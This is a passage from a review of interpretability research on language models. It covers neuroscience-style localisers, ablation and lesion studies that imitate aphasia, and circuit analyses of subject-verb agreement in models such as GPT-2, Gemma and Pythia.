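Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, which weakens the first part of this argument. An outlier ranks highly only if it reliably responds more to sentences than to non-words. Some outliers might do so, since strings of non-words are unusual input in many ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not report whether their selected units included outliers.

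The second part of the argument is stronger, because a random 1% of units will usually miss most of the outliers. Some results suggest that a few units have a disproportionate effect. In Gemma-2B, ablating 46 selected units brought BLiMP accuracy close to chance. In LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy was still 74.8% with 512 selected units ablated but fell to 51.2% with 1,024. Ablating a random 0.5% of units in Gemma-2B hardly changed accuracy, but ablating a random 1% lowered average accuracy to 72.2%. One would expect that average if two of the three random sets were harmless and the third happened to include a critical unit.

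AlKhamissi and colleagues also did not test whether ablating the language units spares abilities unrelated to language. They explain that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it cannot perform any task presented in words. In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. This separation was a main reason to look for a distinct language network in models, but these ablations provide no equivalent evidence.

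### Localisers for social and mathematical tasks

If contrasting two kinds of input reliably finds the units behind an ability, it should also work for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with two more localisers from neuroscience. One contrasts stories about a person with a false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map, and the other contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Both gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating the units selected by the false-belief contrast lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 81.8% to 77.1%, but ablating random units lowered it to 46.9%.

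*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study by a team that included two of the same researchers. They applied these two localisers to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the top 1% of units and compared the damage with that from ablating 15 random sets and the 1% of units that were least active during the task.

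Ablating the top units did not cause significantly more damage than ablating the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, ablating the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones. Ablating the mathematical units also did more harm than ablating the social units on all three social benchmarks. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the localisers do not reliably identify the units that performance on these tasks depends on. They suggest using broader sets of stimuli, since the social localiser used only ten stories of each kind.

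These failures show that a unit can respond strongly during a task without contributing much to it. They do not refute the language localiser, which outperformed random selection in all ten models. For language, however, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared only with random sets, and the least active units would also be a useful control.

### Units for 67 grammatical phenomena

Sentences differ from non-words in vocabulary, meaning and grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) used a narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of the 67 sets in BLiMP, they recorded residual-stream activations at the last token of each sentence and selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences. They did this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion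 parameters, from the GPT-2, Llama, Falcon, Phi, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families.

The selection was consistent across different halves of the data. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split a set's 1,000 pairs in half and used each half separately to choose units, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, whereas random selections would share 1%.

The ablation test used one half of the pairs to choose units, then set those units to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, four other models lost between 3.9 and 5.5, and DeepSeek lost 0.76. Phenomena with more consistent units were not significantly more vulnerable to ablation.

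The advantage over random units also depended on how many units the researchers ablated and what they put in their place:

| Units ablated | Replacement | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

For the third row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced all the ablated units with one number, the mean over every unit in every layer, rather than with each unit's own average. In five of the seven models this number was almost zero, so the ablation was nearly the same as setting the units to zero. The check therefore does not show whether the drop would remain with a gentler replacement.

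Ablating 1% of units lowered Mistral-7B's BLiMP score by 21.6 points when AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units with the sentence localiser, which contrasts sentences with non-words, and by 12.7 points when Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose them by contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. For GPT-2-XL, the drops were 8.5 and 4.1 points. Units chosen specifically for grammar thus mattered less on a grammar test than units chosen for language in general. This suggests that the sentence localiser also finds units that the models need for almost everything, rather than mainly grammatical machinery.

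### Controls for outliers

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether their selection of units was determined by outliers, units that rank highly whatever the contrast. They took only the grammatical sentences of each set, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and repeated the selection separately on two halves of the data. Outliers would have been selected in both halves, but the overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance. Consistent with this, no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, although one unit in Gemma was in the top 1% for 52.

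These results answer the objection that the method selects outliers only because their activations are large, but they do not explain why ablation reduces accuracy. A unit can respond to grammatical errors and also be an outlier that the whole network depends on, in which case removing it would reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to that response. The random sets cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not match them to the selected units by activation size. Ablating the units for one phenomenon and testing the others would also help show whether the effect is specific, but the study reports ablation results only for the phenomenon used to choose the units.

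### Units shared across types of agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also measured how many units the phenomena have in common. They found the clearest pattern for three kinds of agreement: determiner-noun agreement, subject-verb agreement, and the agreement of a pronoun with the noun it refers to. The table shows the average percentage of selected units that two BLiMP sets share:

| Type of agreement | With sets of the same type | With other types of agreement | With other phenomena |
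|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and noun | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Other categories in BLiMP were less coherent. Two quantifier sets, for instance, shared on average 2.1% of their units, less than the 3.0% they shared with sets from other categories. The researchers conclude that the models have no general-purpose syntax units, but that agreement is a real category in them. Fekete and Bjerva's clustering of attention heads had also grouped determiner-noun agreement with subject-verb agreement in RoBERTa.

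Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words rather than to agreement. In a further control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units selected by this contrast had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, compared with 15–23% between different types of agreement. The researchers take the lower figure as evidence that the agreement units are mainly syntactic. But the difference is small for pronouns, and the agreement units overlapped more with the units for changed words than with those for other grammatical phenomena.

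The evidence for sharing is also correlational, because the researchers did not ablate the units that the three types of agreement share. They say further interventions are needed to find out how much these units matter.

When the researchers searched the outputs of the attention and MLP modules separately, the units they selected for agreement were mostly in the MLP modules. The units they selected for negative polarity, binding and filler-gap dependencies were in the attention modules. The researchers suggest that MLPs handle more local relations and attention handles more distant ones. Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the last layers.

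### Agreement units in other languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the comparison in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma and benchmarks similar to BLiMP. In Russian, different types of agreement shared 22–26% of their units with each other and 16–19% with other phenomena. The difference is in the same direction as in English but smaller.

The Chinese results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Sets on pronoun number shared 31.8% of their units with each other, but different types of agreement shared only 0.5–2.5%, close to the 1% expected by chance. The types may have less in common in Chinese. One of them is agreement between a noun and its classifier, a word that is used with numerals and determiners and depends on meaning, such as an object's shape.

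Russian and English agreement sets shared an average of 10.0% of their units, and Chinese and English sets shared 2.2%. To test whether this difference reflects grammatical similarity, the researchers compared subject-verb agreement units in Gemma across 57 languages. Languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46 over 1,586 pairs). In a wider set of 90 languages, overlap ranged from zero for Tamil and Breton to 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Related languages also tend to have similar vocabulary and often the same script, which could account for some of the correlation.

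A multilingual model learns many languages at once, which makes it hard to isolate the influence of one language on another. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on only two languages each. The second was always English, and the first was one of 15 languages ranging from German to Japanese. They varied how long each model trained on its first language before English text appeared, and filtered out sentences that mixed languages.

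The researchers then identified the neurons involved in English grammar. How much these neurons overlapped across languages depended on how similar the model's first language was to English, and this relationship was stronger in models that had trained longer on their first language. The researchers controlled these models' exposure to each language, and the result supports the correlation found in Gemma.

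Issam and colleagues used ablation to study priming, the effect of putting a first-language translation before an English test sentence. The translation can help the model prefer the grammatical English sentence, or it can raise the chance of an error that resembles the first language. Ablating attention units in the deep layers changed these effects, while the MLP units were not responsible for them. Priming also shifted the active grammar neurons from the middle layers to the last ones. The layers where a skill appears can therefore depend on the preceding text, which makes it harder to assign the skill to a fixed location.

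### Language competence neurons

Localisers rank units by how differently they respond to two kinds of input. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, instead ranked the neurons of GPT-2-XL by their contribution to the right answer. For each test item, they multiplied a neuron's activation by the gradient of

log(probability of the right word ÷ probability of the wrong word)

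and added up the results over half of the items. They then ablated the top 5 or 50 neurons and tested the model on the other half. They also doubled the activations of the same neurons, which localiser studies usually do not do.

The tests came from psycholinguistics:

- **Sound and gender:** English speakers tend to associate invented names that end in a vowel, like "Pelcra", with women, and names that end in a consonant, like "Pelcrad", with men.
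- **Implicit causality:** In "Gary scared Anna because…", people expect the reason to concern Gary. In "Gary feared Anna because…", they expect it to concern Anna.
- **Sound and shape:** People associate "bouba" with round shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones.

The score is the average difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right and wrong words:

| Test | Intact | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated | Random 50 ablated | Top 50 doubled |
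|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 1.13 |
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 3.47 |
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.38 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-2-XL has specific neurons for the abilities it displays, but none for matching sounds to shapes. The results for implicit causality are the most convincing, because doubling the activations of the top 50 neurons made the effect almost six times as large on new sentences. General damage to the network is unlikely to strengthen a specific and correct preference, so the outlier explanation is weak here.

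The other two tests provide less evidence. In the test of sound and gender, the intact model's preference was only marginally significant (p = 0.053, 16 test items). In the test of sound and shape, the model showed no significant preference that an ablation could remove, so the result cannot show whether the ability would depend on a few neurons in a model that had it.

The neurons also may not represent the competences themselves. Both successful tests apparently require a choice between "he" and "she", and neurons rank higher if they directly influence this choice. Such neurons might only turn information from earlier layers into a pronoun. Running the sound and gender test with the implicit causality neurons ablated would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Duan and colleagues tested each set of neurons only on its own task.

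## Lesions that make a model write like a person with aphasia

Most of the ablation studies so far scored a model on its choice between two words or sentences, or on its perplexity. Neither score shows what a damaged model would write. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) removed one attention matrix from layer 12 of a small Gemma 3 model. The model then described a scene by repeating "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. Each sentence was grammatical, so a minimal-pair test could easily miss the problem.

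Clinicians have long described such failures in people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that often lack function words and word endings, but they understand others relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little, substitute wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. If lesions (ablations meant to imitate brain damage) in different parts of a model reproduced these two patterns, the result would be a double dissociation.

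### Early attempts to imitate patients

*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes lesions in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers removed individual experts, tested the model on syntax and meaning, and then retrained the remaining parts to see whether they could compensate.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE, with an ordinary transformer, OLMo. They trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia and ranked components by weight times gradient, the score Zhang and colleagues used to find their "core linguistic region". They then overwrote up to 2% of the components with random weights and tested the models on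 text versions of questions from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test.

Damaging the top-ranked components lowered the total score more than damaging the same number of random ones, but this ranking tends to favour outliers. The total score also measures the severity of the damage, not its type. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions led to similar scores, and the two sets of components had very similar profiles on BLiMP. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster, but this difference in severity does not establish a dissociation.

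*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a closer match on a narrower task. Lesions of a model that processes both images and text reproduced the naming errors of stroke survivors, including the complete error profiles of some individuals. However, the model replaced words with similar-sounding ones much less often than the patients who make this error most. Having many lesions to choose from also makes it easier to find one that matches a particular patient.

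### Attention and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues damaged every part of five models and recorded what went wrong, rather than searching for lesions that resemble a particular type of aphasia. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and had about 1 billion parameters each. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer. Attention has four such matrices. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The MLP, or feed-forward part, has three, called gate, up and down. In total, the researchers made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 responses.

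They scored the responses with the Text Aphasia Battery, which adapts a clinical test to written text. It includes open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about your first job", comprehension questions, and words or sentences to repeat. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as missing function words, invented words and drifting off topic.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. To compare the kinds of symptoms, Roll and colleagues matched lesions by model, layer and severity, and computed

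distance = √(sum over all symptoms of (feed-forward rate − attention rate)²)

The distance was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and 8.05 points when the lesions removed the whole matrix. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest distance.

The difference is therefore reliable but small, about as large as the change from one level of severity to the next. When a classifier had to infer the kind of lesion from the symptoms of a model it had not been trained on, it was only 55.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

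Feed-forward lesions made the meaning unclear more often than attention lesions did, by 2.7 points. Roll and colleagues also describe attention lesions as more harmful to fluency, but false starts, a fluency symptom, were 1.0 point more common after feed-forward lesions. This was one of the clearest differences in their matched comparison. Individual symptoms are also hard to score. Gemini's agreement with a second model was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and its agreement with a third was close to chance (0.03).

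The effects also depended on the lesion's depth. Missing function words and word endings were most common after lesions in the earliest layers, and fluency problems after lesions about 60% of the way through the model. Lesions more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect.

### Comparisons with intact models and random lesions

Many of the symptoms were present before any damage. The table shows how often the average symptom in each category appeared in stories told by people, most of whom had aphasia, and in the models' responses to open requests:

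| Category of symptom | People | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Syntax | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Speech sounds | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition, set phrases, off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

The lesioned models resembled the intact models far more than they resembled people, partly because many of the lesions were mild or in late layers. The models also always chose the most probable next token, which makes small models prone to repeating themselves. A symptom in a lesioned model is therefore not necessarily a result of the lesion. However, symptoms that the intact models already had do not explain the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions, because both kinds started from the same models.

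Roll and colleagues compared targeted lesions in one Gemma model with random lesions of equal size. Removing the key matrices from the first 13 layers shortened responses to about a tenth of their normal length, while removing as many random weights did not shorten them. Yet 80% of responses had at least one symptom after the targeted lesion and 83% after the random ones. For the gate matrices, the figures were 90% and 97%. Removing the gate matrices reduced the output to punctuation, so the targeted lesions clearly had a different effect, but counting symptoms did not reveal it.

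### Searching for heads that produce a diagnosis

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and searches for lesions that make a model's text resemble a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks that clinicians also give to patients.

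They trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts of people with and without aphasia doing these tasks. It assigns a text to one of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, two milder types combined, or "model scrambles". The last class covers failures typical of machines, such as stray brackets and endless loops, and had 259 training examples. On new transcripts with no duplicates in the data, the classifier was 83.3% accurate overall, but it recognised only 38% of those from people with Wernicke's aphasia.

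The search algorithm, CLAMP, uses the classifier to choose attention heads:

1. Remove each head alone, and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target type for the resulting answer.
2. Remove the top head, then the top two, and so on, until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. If the set has more than 64 heads, restore large blocks of them as long as the probability stays above 0.5.
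4. Restore further heads until restoring any one of those left would bring the probability down to 0.5 or below.

For most models, a lesion tested with the Cinderella task counted only if the model did not deny knowing the story. The researchers ran the search on seven older models with both tasks and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia), and CLAMP reached the target in 38 of the 42 settings. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label for 90% of the lesioned models' answers. For example, Llama-2-13B-chat with 101 of its 1,600 heads removed answered the Cinderella request with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me.", which the classifier labelled as Broca's aphasia.

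A similar search that removed important weights instead of heads succeeded in 25 settings. The researchers conclude that lesions of heads work better, but the result depends on the search method as well. They also tried repeatedly sampling random sets and favouring the components that appeared in the best ones:

| Components removed | Successes when grown and pruned | Successes when sampled |
|---|---|---|
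| Heads | 38 | 23 |
| MLP weights | 18 | 36 |
| Attention weights | 26 | – |
| MLP weights, then attention weights | 25 | – |

With sampling, lesions of MLP weights did better than lesions of attention heads, although 6 of the 36 successful answers contained repetition, compared with none of CLAMP's 38.

### Does the label identify a mechanism?

CLAMP keeps any lesion that produces the label, so its success rate shows that such lesions exist, not that the removed heads normally perform the function that patients have lost. The search can also succeed because the classifier makes a mistake. With 13 heads removed, Pythia-6.9B answered the sandwich request with "You have to ask for it!" The classifier labelled this as Broca's aphasia, apparently because it was short, although the sentence is complete and grammatical.

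New prompts are a better test, because heads needed for grammar in a story should also be needed for grammar in a recipe. CLAMP found 54 successful lesions across all 11 models in the study, including four newer Qwen3.5 models. Of these lesions, 32 were for Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to the other task and to open requests from the Text Aphasia Battery.

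Some lesions are also too large to locate anything. One Broca lesion removed 578 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-6.9B, and another removed 316 of the 384 in Pythia-1.4B. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* acknowledges that the layers where large lesions lie partly reflect the order in which CLAMP added heads. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing any one of 1,305 heads left the Cinderella answer unchanged word for word, so these heads tied in the ranking. CLAMP adds tied heads from the first layer upwards. For one Wernicke lesion in Llama-2-7B-chat, it built a set of 740 heads, more than 560 of them tied, and then reduced the set to 276.

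Restoring the normal output of a single head while the model read the request usually removed the label, but 80% of the answers were then scrambles and 13% resembled healthy speech. The researchers infer that the heads form a circuit. Another possible explanation is that pruning stops just above the threshold, where almost any change can remove the label. Removing a random direction from the model's activations undid at least 50 of the 54 lesions.

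None of the searches compared with CLAMP removes the same number of heads at random, so the comparisons do not show how often removing 100 or 500 random heads would produce the same label.

The models seem to represent differences between the types of aphasia. The researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations on transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, then added it to the intact model's activations. On new prompts, the classifier identified the intended type in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models.

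### Is there a double dissociation?

The Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. In total, they shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Tied heads explain only part of this overlap, since the lesions still shared 383 heads without them, compared with 156 expected. If removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation of 0.93).

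The lesions also impaired other abilities. Across all 54 lesions, the models answered a median of 4 out of 15 comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. Every lesion of the Llama-2 models reduced accuracy on world history questions from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, where guessing gives 25%.

Comprehension should be better preserved in Broca's aphasia than in Wernicke's, but the lesioned models tended to show the reverse. In 13 cases, the search found both types of lesion for the same model and task. The model answered fewer items correctly with the Broca lesion than with the Wernicke lesion in nine of these cases, more in two and the same number in two. The counts of correct answers include five repetition items, so they don't measure comprehension alone.

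Roll and colleagues found that attention and feed-forward lesions differ in their average symptom rates, but these differences do not show one skill failing while another survives. In a small test with minimal pairs, they removed 75% of the gate weights from an early layer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell by 52.5 points on syntax and 30 points on meaning, which is at most a partial single dissociation.

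### Limits of the comparison with patients

Neither group claims that a damaged model has aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* treats the classifier's labels as aids to analysis rather than clinical diagnoses and does not equate sets of heads with brain regions. Its evidence comes from two tasks in English.

Roll and colleagues use the names of symptoms only to describe text. A missing function word in a model's output does not imply that the model has the production problem that causes the omission in a patient, and text cannot show the effort or rhythm of speech. The people and the models also responded to different requests. The effects of some lesions resembled certain types of aphasia when the researchers looked for similarities, but symptoms combined differently in people and models. In a set of texts annotated by speech-language pathologists, 50 of 306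 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of the 255 from language models. Roll and colleagues infer that the symptoms of human aphasia depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and that damage to other language systems would not necessarily produce them.

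## Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A lesion that reduces a model's text to fragments damages many abilities at once, so it reveals little about how any one of them works. Researchers have learned more by studying how the network implements a single rule, and they have studied subject-verb agreement most closely.

To choose the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to register that "keys" is plural, carry that information to the position of "cabinet", where it predicts the next word, and favour "are" over "is". Ablating a component can harm agreement by disrupting any of these steps, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show which step the component performs.

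### Neurons and heads in GPT-2 and Gemma

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2's neurons one at a time. They replaced each neuron's activation with the value it has when the subject of the sentence is switched between singular and plural, and measured how this changed the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. They used six sentence structures with 300 examples each.

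When the verb directly followed the subject, the strongest neurons had larger effects in higher layers. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues infer that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. Part of the difference comes from the task. A model predicts an adjacent verb at the subject's position, so it does not need to carry the subject's number to a later position.

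Similar structures also shared more of their most influential neurons. However, the researchers reported this for the layer that best matched their expectations. They found no consistent pattern for attention heads, and because they tested neurons one at a time, they could not tell how many a model needs. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) describes a search for whole circuits that found none whose ablation substantially reduced agreement, possibly because several circuits each compute the subject's number. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for a subject's number hardly overlapped with those for the number of a pronoun's referent, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues later found units shared across types of agreement in larger models.

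Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) report in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* that swapping the output of attention head 7 in layer 13 of Gemma 2B had the largest effect on the verb, in both English and Spanish. The head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responded to this signal, promoting plural verbs when its activation was positive and singular verbs when it was negative.

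The researchers then added the direction they had found in English to the head's output on Spanish sentences. This switched the model from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the reverse effect. The other top predictions hardly changed, so the intervention was selective. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a head with a similar role, though in a different layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction changed the number of the Spanish verb only for plural subjects.

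These studies examined finished models, whereas Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed agreement and three other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each saved checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit of heads and MLPs that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. In Pythia-160M, some heads lost their roles during training and others took over. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm stays the same when the heads change, but they tested this only on a task about names. In that task, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

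### Sparse feature circuits

Heads and MLPs are large components that do many things. Single neurons are smaller, but often respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore built agreement circuits from features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum:

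activation vector = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the current vector. The term b is the same for every input. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the amounts, so only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders 64 times as many features as the vector had coordinates. An experimenter can ablate a feature by fixing its f at its average value.

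In Pythia-70M, circuits with fewer than 100 features and error terms kept most of the model's performance on agreement. Circuits built from ordinary coordinates needed about 1,500 of them to keep half of the model's performance. People rated the interpretability of the features most important for agreement at 62 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons.

The error terms complicate the comparison because each is a whole vector that nobody has interpreted. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 upwards, because the lowest layers mostly handle specific words.

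A circuit for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" contained 86 features and error terms, which were interpreted by hand. Some features detected the subject's number and promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundaries of the phrase after the subject and helped move information about the number to the end of that phrase. The circuit gives an informative account of all three jobs, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, so it leaves out most of what the model does.

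### Equally small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that much of the advantage of features came from what they had been compared with. Earlier researchers had compared features with the coordinates of an MLP's output, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed. Using the neurons' activations before this mixing made agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that information tends to line up with individual neurons because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

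They closed the remaining gap with a better way of ranking neurons. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. The neuron circuits were now as small as circuits of features, with no error terms. But the 200 neurons are not a complete mechanism, because the experiment left the attention heads running normally.

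The ranking method is relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP* to correct the errors of ordinary gradient estimates. They tested both methods on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, using the task about names. The gradient estimates had almost no correlation with the measured effects of swapping those outputs (0.006), while the relevance patching estimates had a correlation of 0.956.

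Like the first-order Taylor estimate, relevance patching multiplies the change in an activation by a slope and needs only one backward pass. But it runs that pass through a simplified version of the model, in which each nonlinear step behaves like multiplication by a constant, so the slope differs from the true gradient. For example, the attention weights keep the values they had on the current sentence.

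A single neuron in Llama shows why relevance patching helps. Its nonlinear function turns an input x into x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. At x = −1.28, the output is at its minimum of −0.28, so the slope is zero. The ordinary estimate therefore predicts that changing x to 0 would have no effect, when in fact this would raise the output by 0.28. Relevance patching holds σ(x) at its current value of 0.218 and correctly predicts a change of 1.28 × 0.218 = 0.28.

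A drawback of holding the attention weights constant is that neurons get a score of zero if they affect the verb only by changing where a head attends.

### Agreement during training

Yao and colleagues used relevance patching to follow agreement through the training of Pythia-1b and ten versions of Pythia-410M. Their main sentences had the form "The guard near the doctors", with 16 nouns for people and six prepositions. The model had to choose between "is", "was" or "has" and the corresponding plural forms. At each checkpoint, the researchers took these steps:

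1. Rank all MLP neurons at the subject's position by relevance patching, using 400 pairs of sentences.
2. Ablate and swap growing sets of the top-ranked neurons on 192 other pairs.
3. Estimate the smallest set with both a necessity and a sufficiency of at least 50%.
4. Ablate and swap each attention head at the position where the model predicts the verb.

At step 512 of 143,000, the models chose singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the Pythia-410M models was 96.9%. At the end, the figures were 94.8% and 91.7%. The components responsible changed much more than the accuracy did. The table shows Pythia-1b, with each head's score being the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. L15 H7 means head 7 in layer 15, with both numbers counted from zero:

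| Training step | Neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons fell steeply and then rose slightly. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of the 21 were still in the final set. Meanwhile, the most important head changed from L15 H7 to L13 H7.

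To connect the two changes, Yao and colleagues swapped each important neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while preventing it from affecting one of the heads. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the neurons acted mainly through L15 H7. Later, many acted through both heads, and by the end most acted through L13 H7. The network thus kept many of the same number-detecting neurons, but their information came to pass mostly through a different head.

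Yao and colleagues suggest that the large early circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. They did not test this explanation.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues assembled a small circuit by hand. They began with L13 H7 and 21 neurons, chosen partly by relevance patching and partly by how strongly each neuron wrote to a direction that encodes number. They then removed the three neurons whose loss made the least difference. The remaining components correspond to the three jobs:

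- **Registering the number:** Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural subjects. One has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, but about −0.10 on both singular nouns and words that are not nouns.
- **Carrying it:** L13 H7 brings the number to the position where the model predicts the verb. (The important head in Gemma 2B has the same label by coincidence.)
- **Choosing the verb:** Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 respond to the number that arrives. Three promote the right verb form and five oppose it.

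The circuit thus detects plurals and has no separate detectors for singular subjects, which is consistent with the model always choosing singular verbs early on. The Italian LSTMs also defaulted to the singular. The five opposing neurons are harder to explain. Ablating all of them increased the model's preference for the right verb by 24.7%.

Ablating the whole circuit reduced the log-probability gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping its activations changed the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%. For comparison, the researchers intervened on L13 H7 together with all of the more than 100,000 MLP neurons in the same layers and positions. Necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency to 88%, so the 18 neurons had nearly as much effect as the full set.

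Most of the effect comes from the head, which has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% alone. Its output has 256 dimensions, but a single direction accounts for all of the head's effect, and ablating the other 255 slightly improved agreement. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already found that one head in Gemma also writes the subject's number along a single direction.

Yao and colleagues also tested the other neurons in those layers and positions by replacing their activations with ones from random sentences, while leaving the circuit unchanged. The gap stayed at 3.54 even when the random sentence's subject had the opposite grammatical number.

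### Tests on other sentences

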